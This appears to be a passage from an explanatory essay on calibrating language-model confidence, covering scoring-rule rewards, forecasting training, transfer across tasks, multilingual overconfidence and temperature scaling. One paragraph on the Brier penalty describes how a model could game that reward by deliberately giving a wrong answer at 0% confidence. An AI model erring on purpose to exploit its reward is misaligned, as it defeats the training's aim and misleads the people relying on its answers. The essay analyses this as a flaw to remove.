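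The model trained on human choices was too pessimistic. It identified only 46% of the reactions that worked, compared with 85% for the other model. The two disagreed on 23 reactions. The model trained on human choices predicted that all 23 would fail, and it was wrong about 16. Training on selected experiments therefore doesn't always make a model optimistic. Here the chemists had explored so few conditions that the training data contained little evidence that reactions would work elsewhere.

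Training on random data improved discrimination more than it improved the overall predicted success rate. Of the 110 reactions, 41 succeeded. The published rates imply that the model trained on human choices predicted about 31 successes and the model trained on random data about 54, so both totals were off by similar amounts. These are yes-or-no predictions, so they don't measure calibration directly.

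The test also favoured the random training set, because the team had generated the test reactions at random. On reactions that chemists would normally choose, the gap might have been smaller or reversed. For finding new compounds, though, unfamiliar conditions are the right thing to test. In a further experiment, the team took six amines and tested ten conditions for each that only the model trained on random reactions predicted would work. All six amines gave at least one good crystal. For two other amines, each model predicted success under some conditions where the other predicted failure. The model trained on human choices did slightly better on these, with 16 successes out of 20 against 12.

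If popularity is a poor guide to what works, a model that learns popularity may look skilful without being useful. In 2022 Wiktor Beker and colleagues found that models of a common reaction barely did better than following what was popular in the literature. Genheden, Mårdh and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of the Chemical Context for Buchwald‐Hartwig Coupling Reactions*, trained models on a company's electronic notebooks to suggest what chemicals to add to a reaction. The recorded choice was among the top three suggestions about 90% of the time. But the models need regular retraining because chemists' habits change, which suggests that the models learn partly what chemists do, not only what works.

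It is unclear how far these results carry over to language models. Unlike a table of reactions, prose often explains why an experiment failed, but a few reports of failure could have little influence among a vast number of other documents. Training Ibis0 on biological hypotheses showed that a language model can learn from negative outcomes. However, half of its training hypotheses were false, so the result doesn't show the effect of adding some failures to a mostly positive literature. Lee's proposed test would put failed trials in the prompt rather than the training data.

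### A reward for honest probabilities

Developers often teach models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem several times and training makes the highly rewarded attempts more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Like right-or-wrong marking in benchmarks, this favours guessing over declining to answer, because declining always scores 0. It also doesn't reward accurate statements of confidence. An answer with a 40% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.4 whether the model states 40% or 100% confidence.

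Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty from this reward, namely the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence of c, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²] = p² − (c − p)².

The last term is zero when c = p, so the model does best by stating the true chance that its answer is right. The remaining term, p², increases with that chance, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

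| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong reward | With Brier penalty, stating the true chance | With Brier penalty, stating 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.16 | −0.20 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.80 |

A guess with a 10% chance of being right still scores slightly higher on average than not answering, if the model labels it as 10%. The new reward allows guessing but penalises a guess that the model presents as knowledge. Users can then choose the confidence level below which they ignore an answer.

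With the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, while an honest answer at 40% confidence would lose 0.24 on average. Adding the reward for correctness removes this incentive to err deliberately, because the honest answer then scores 0.16 on average and the deliberate error scores zero. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, penalises the same honest answer by 0.67 on average, so that answer's total is negative even with 0.4 added for correctness, and the deliberate error scores higher. Damani and colleagues prove that adding a large enough reward for correctness removes the incentive for any proper scoring rule with a bounded penalty.

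The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model had to answer those with some or all of the evidence missing. They then tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

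| Training | Accuracy, same task | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward apparently gave a confidence close to 100% every time. A model that always gives 100% confidence and is right 63% of the time has an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.5, exactly the values in the table. The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task but lowered accuracy by about one point.

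The prompts also differed, because the model with the Brier penalty learned to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number. That difference explains only a small part of the improvement. When the other model wrote the same kind of analysis, its ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the model trained with the penalty still had an ECE of 0.09.

### Five rules with the same ideal forecast

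In theory, all proper scoring rules reward the same forecast, but they differ in how heavily they penalise particular mistakes. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it 10% and another gave it 1%. The Brier penalties are fairly close, at 0.81 and 0.98. The logarithmic penalties are 2.3 and 4.6, so the forecaster who said 1% loses twice as much.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested whether the choice of scoring rule affects what a model learns. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 settled questions about news events, using each of five rules in turn, and tested it on 965 others. The five rules included the spherical score, which is another standard rule, as well as Beta(2,8), which gives more weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8), which gives more weight to errors near 50%.

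| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Every rule improved the Brier score, and four of the five cut the ECE by about half or more. The fifth, Beta(8,8), barely improved calibration. A likely reason is that it gives nearly the same score to all probabilities well below 50%, and most good forecasts were in that range because only 28.5% of the test events happened. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

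The models trained with the Brier and logarithmic rewards had almost the same Brier score but seemed to reach it differently. In a statistical model of the errors, more of the Brier-trained model's gain came from useful information, and more of the log-trained model's gain came from steadier forecasts. This difference held when Turtel and colleagues repeated both runs with three random seeds, but the small differences in overall performance depended on the seed. They ran the other three rules only once, and one model wrote about seven times as much text in training as another. The study is therefore good evidence that the choice of rule can matter, but weak evidence that any particular rule is better.

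The training algorithm can also undo the incentive for honesty. GRPO, a popular algorithm, samples several forecasts for the same question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. In its standard form, it then divides the difference by the spread of rewards in the group. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this division can change the probability a model learns to report.

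Suppose an event has a 20% chance and the sampled forecasts are all close to 20%. With a Brier reward, a small change in the forecast changes the reward four times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't. The larger changes should balance the smaller ones because they occur a quarter as often. Dividing the rewards by their spread makes the changes the same size, so the cases in which the event happens count for only a quarter of what they should. The effective odds fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 16, and training pushes the forecast towards 6%. This target falls further as the forecasts fall.

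Ye and colleagues found in experiments with GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, that the division made forecasts too extreme and worsened their scores. The model's top choice was right about as often as before, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Turtel and colleagues also left the division out.

Single outcomes are noisy feedback. If an event with a 30% chance doesn't happen, a forecast of 0% gets a higher reward than the correct forecast of 30%. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) measured the effect of this noise using school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. The reward used a random yes or no instead of the true answer, and the answer set the chance of yes, so an answer of 40 meant a 40% chance. In one run the model learned nearly as well as it did from the true answers, but in another it did little better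 than a model that got no useful feedback.

Levy therefore trained small models on prediction-market prices instead of outcomes. The predictions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model were closer to the market prices than those of the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, most scientific hypotheses have no market price, and a model trained this way will also learn any errors in the prices. The results of Turtel and colleagues suggest that single outcomes are good enough to train on when there are thousands of them.

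### What carries over to new subjects

Training on questions with known answers improves calibration beyond the edge of human knowledge only if the improvement generalizes to questions without known answers. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether such training generalizes across tasks. They trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict whether it could answer a trivia question, sampling 30 answers to each question and using the share that were correct as the training target. They then applied the trivia-trained predictor to other tasks and compared it with one trained on trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, a text-completion task.

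| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| School word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

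A predictor trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well but gave them poor probabilities. Feedback on arithmetic questions reduced its Brier score by almost four fifths. On LAMBADA, the predictor gave low probabilities to everything. It was mostly underconfident on unfamiliar tasks, but the direction of its miscalibration was no more predictable than the size. On word problems, which neither version had trained on, the trivia-only predictor was underconfident and the more broadly trained one was overconfident.

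Two years later, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues reported better transfer in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know* (2024). They fine-tuned models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on graded answers and found that about 1,000 were enough to beat simpler methods. Almost none of the training questions came from the social sciences, yet the confidence estimates worked about as well there as in other subjects. After training, the models were also less confident on questions with no known answer.

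Kapoor and colleagues tested what the models had learned by replacing the answers in the training data with wrong ones but keeping the original grades. The models could then learn only which kinds of question tended to get a bad grade, and they still did moderately well. Models trained on the real answers did significantly better, so they had also learned something about how answers relate to questions. In another test, a Mistral model predicted a LLaMA model's errors better than the LLaMA model did. Much of the skill apparently comes from general knowledge of which questions are hard and which answers look wrong, not from a model's access to internal information about what it knows.

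That kind of knowledge should transfer between exam subjects, since people have already answered the questions and written about what makes them difficult. It may transfer less well to untested hypotheses, because nobody has a record of which kinds of hypothesis usually fail in a new field, and a wrong hypothesis can look exactly like a right one until somebody tests it.

With the Brier reward, as in Kadavath's arithmetic test, the model's ranking of its answers held up better than its level of confidence. In Damani and colleagues' main experiment, the AUROC was 0.69 on the training task and 0.68 on the others, while the ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. Training had improved the ranking on all the tasks, but the probabilities were well calibrated only on the kind of question the model was trained on. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error on new tasks is often still high, and they found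 that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

A second model, trained on 15,000 mathematics problems, had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects. Showing it 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis before this training lowered its ECE on other subjects to 0.18, but also reduced its accuracy on them from 51% to 44%.

Ibis0 seemed to do the reverse, but its calibration may have carried over only because half the hypotheses were true in every field. That explanation doesn't apply to Damani and colleagues' model, because its accuracy differed between the training task and the other tasks.

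In *ALPHABET*, training on 1,028 prediction-market questions also improved the model's forecasts on FutureX, a separate set of questions. This is evidence that the model hadn't merely adapted to one benchmark, but both sets concern public events. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), lists calibration on unfamiliar kinds of question among the field's remaining needs.

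### Confidence that spreads further than knowledge

Training that isn't meant to affect confidence can make models overconfident on subjects it never covers. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small open models to follow instructions, using data in widely spoken languages. They then gave the models exam questions in 42 languages and measured the models' confidence from token probabilities.

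The clearest case is Yoruba, which didn't appear in the fine-tuning data. The model became more confident in its Yoruba answers but no more accurate. Averaged over all 42 languages, accuracy rose a little, but confidence usually rose by more. In the worst case, Gemma2-2B's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 37.2%, while its ECE rose from 0.05 to 0.32. The other two models changed much less. LLaMA-3.1-8B gained less than a point of accuracy on the same data, and its ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.07.

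Huang and colleagues largely prevented this with label smoothing, which changes the probabilities a model is trained to give. Ordinary training sets a target of 100% for the right choice. A smoothing rate of 10% spreads a tenth of that evenly over all the choices. With four choices, the target becomes 92.5% for the right one and 2.5% for each of the others, so the model is never rewarded for approaching certainty. The ECE of Gemma2-2B fell to 0.04 and that of LLaMA-3.1-8B to 0.03, with almost no change in accuracy.

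Smoothing worked without any training data in Yoruba or the other rare languages. But it lowers the target by the same amount on every question, whether or not the model knows the answer, so it can prevent fine-tuning from inflating confidence overall but can't teach a model which Yoruba questions it will get wrong. It was also less effective on a harder test with up to ten choices per question, where LLaMA's ECE was 0.14 before fine-tuning, 0.16 after fine-tuning without smoothing, and 0.15 after fine-tuning with it.

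### Rescaling after training

A developer can also correct a model's probabilities without changing the model. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a number called the temperature. A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 50%. The developer chooses the temperature that works best on questions with known answers.

Suppose a model rates many claims in a familiar field at 80%, and 70% of them are true. A temperature of about 1.6 corrects the error by turning 80% into 70%. In a new field, the model again rates many claims at 80%, but only 30% are true. The same temperature gives 70%, which is 40 points too high. The model's ratings are the same in both fields, so the developer can detect the difference only with correct answers from the new field.

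In this example, no temperature would be enough, because dividing the log odds by a positive number never moves a probability across 50%. The developer also needs a correction that shifts all the odds up or down. This shift serves as a base rate, which the developer has to learn from the new field.

One correction sometimes works across several subjects. Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed a post-trained model's calibration on several unrelated tests, probably because post-training had made the model overconfident in much the same way on all of them. But errors can differ between subjects, as with the models that were overconfident about toys and underconfident about films.

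As in a survey, a small random sample can be enough. Testing 25 randomly chosen claims in the new field would estimate the 30% success rate with a standard error of about nine percentage points. Using 25 published results instead could make the forecasts worse. With a selection ratio of 20, about 90% of the published claims would be successes, so the developer would raise the forecasts instead of lowering them.

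### Where more feedback stops helping

*ALPHABET* divides a forecaster's shortfall into two parts. The information gap is the loss from not finding available evidence, and the reporting gap is the loss from turning the evidence it found into the wrong probabilities. To measure the two separately, Ye and colleagues saved the news articles the model collected before training and those it collected after, then had several models forecast from each collection.

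The articles collected after training improved the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016, depending on the model. (These scores add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so they run from 0 to 2.) When both versions were given the same articles, the trained version's score was better by about 0.06. It was still better by 0.035 when neither version had any articles. Most of the gain therefore came from the trained version reporting better probabilities, and much of that improvement didn't depend on evidence about the particular event.

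Training on outcomes can close a reporting gap if the outcomes are numerous and representative. It can also teach a model to search better. Neither improvement helps when the evidence doesn't exist yet. For a new type of drug that no trial has tested, changing the reward can stop the model from claiming a 95% chance of success, but it can't reveal whether the right number is 5% or 30%.

New experiments can help, especially if people don't choose all of them. Jia and colleagues recommend listing the options, excluding those that are impossible, unsafe or too expensive, and drawing at random from the rest. The resulting reactions could serve both as training data and as a fair sample for correcting a model's probabilities. This is practical for small laboratory reactions but much harder for drugs, because no company could ethically give patients untested compounds chosen at random.
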